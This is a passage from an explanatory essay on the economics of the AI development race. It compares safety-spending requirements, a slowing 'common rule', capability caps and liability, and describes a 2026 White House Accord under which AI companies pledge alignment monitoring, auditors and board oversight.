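When the companies must spend 25% on safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, judging from Gan's results for more productive safety research. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Gan finds similar offsets, of 26% to 34%, when safety research becomes more productive.

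The common rule does much better mainly because it allows a very long delay. Companies finish in 69 months instead of 18, with capability research nearly halted. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%, not much lower than the 53.6% under the 25% safety requirement. The common rule's much lower risk of 4.1% is therefore partly due to its being a far more extreme intervention.

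A company that followed the 0.06% limit alone would achieve only 27% of the reduction in risk, because its rivals would keep 35% of their computing power in capability research. Gan also finds that if all companies published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the common pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

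### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

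The companies have since agreed to have the internal team and external auditor in place by the end of December 2026 and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. At most, the audits would work like the rules that raise safety spending or make safety research more productive, and companies would offset part of the gain by going faster. But the model doesn't include audits, which could affect speed. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, and an outside auditor might find problems that lead a board to delay a release. Each company's board would still make that decision alone, under the same pressure from rivals.

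The accord could also acquire some legal force through negligence law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. Six large companies with external auditors would be stronger evidence of reasonable practice than the single tug line with radios. A court could then find a developer negligent for having no auditor, but the accord would give the court no standard for judging whether the developer had moved too fast.

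### The case against caps

A cap can make people safer and still leave them worse off. In Trammell's model, with an outside loss of 2 and S = 10, the combined expected payoff to the developer and outsiders is 2.44 with a capability cap of 3, 2.88 with no rule and 2.97 with liability. The cap gives by far the highest chance of survival, but the lost capability is worth more than the extra safety. If the outside loss were above about 3.3, the cap would be better than no rule.

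A regulator could raise the cap as technology improves, and a cap of 7 would do as well as liability here. But the regulator would have to know how much safer the technology had become. Raising the cap because of an advance that didn't work would increase the risk.

A cap also gives the developer less reason to pay for safety research. The advance from S = 4 to S = 10 raises the developer's expected payoff by 1.07 under the cap, compared with 2.13 under the minimum survival standard.

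Gan's common rule maximises the companies' expected payoff, leaving out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. Waiting more than four extra years for AI that surpasses human scientists could delay many medical advances. Someone who gave those benefits a lot of weight would choose a faster pace, but a person more concerned about the lives at risk might accept an even longer delay.

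If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would only add to the risk in this model. The model's companies can't change speed along the way. The calibration fails if the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%, so a long delay could add much less safety.

Governments would also need to measure what they limit. Capability has no agreed unit, and a company might relabel capability research as safety research or customer service. A company could improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up, so enforcing the rule would require inspectors. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that even the accord names no common auditor or single way of testing models. The National Law Review warns that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete.

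A minimum probability of survival would be harder still to enforce, because disasters are so rare. Liability lets a court assess the damage after it happens, which works for accidents like the loss of the barges. But for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone, the rule has to work beforehand, so regulators have to estimate the risk.
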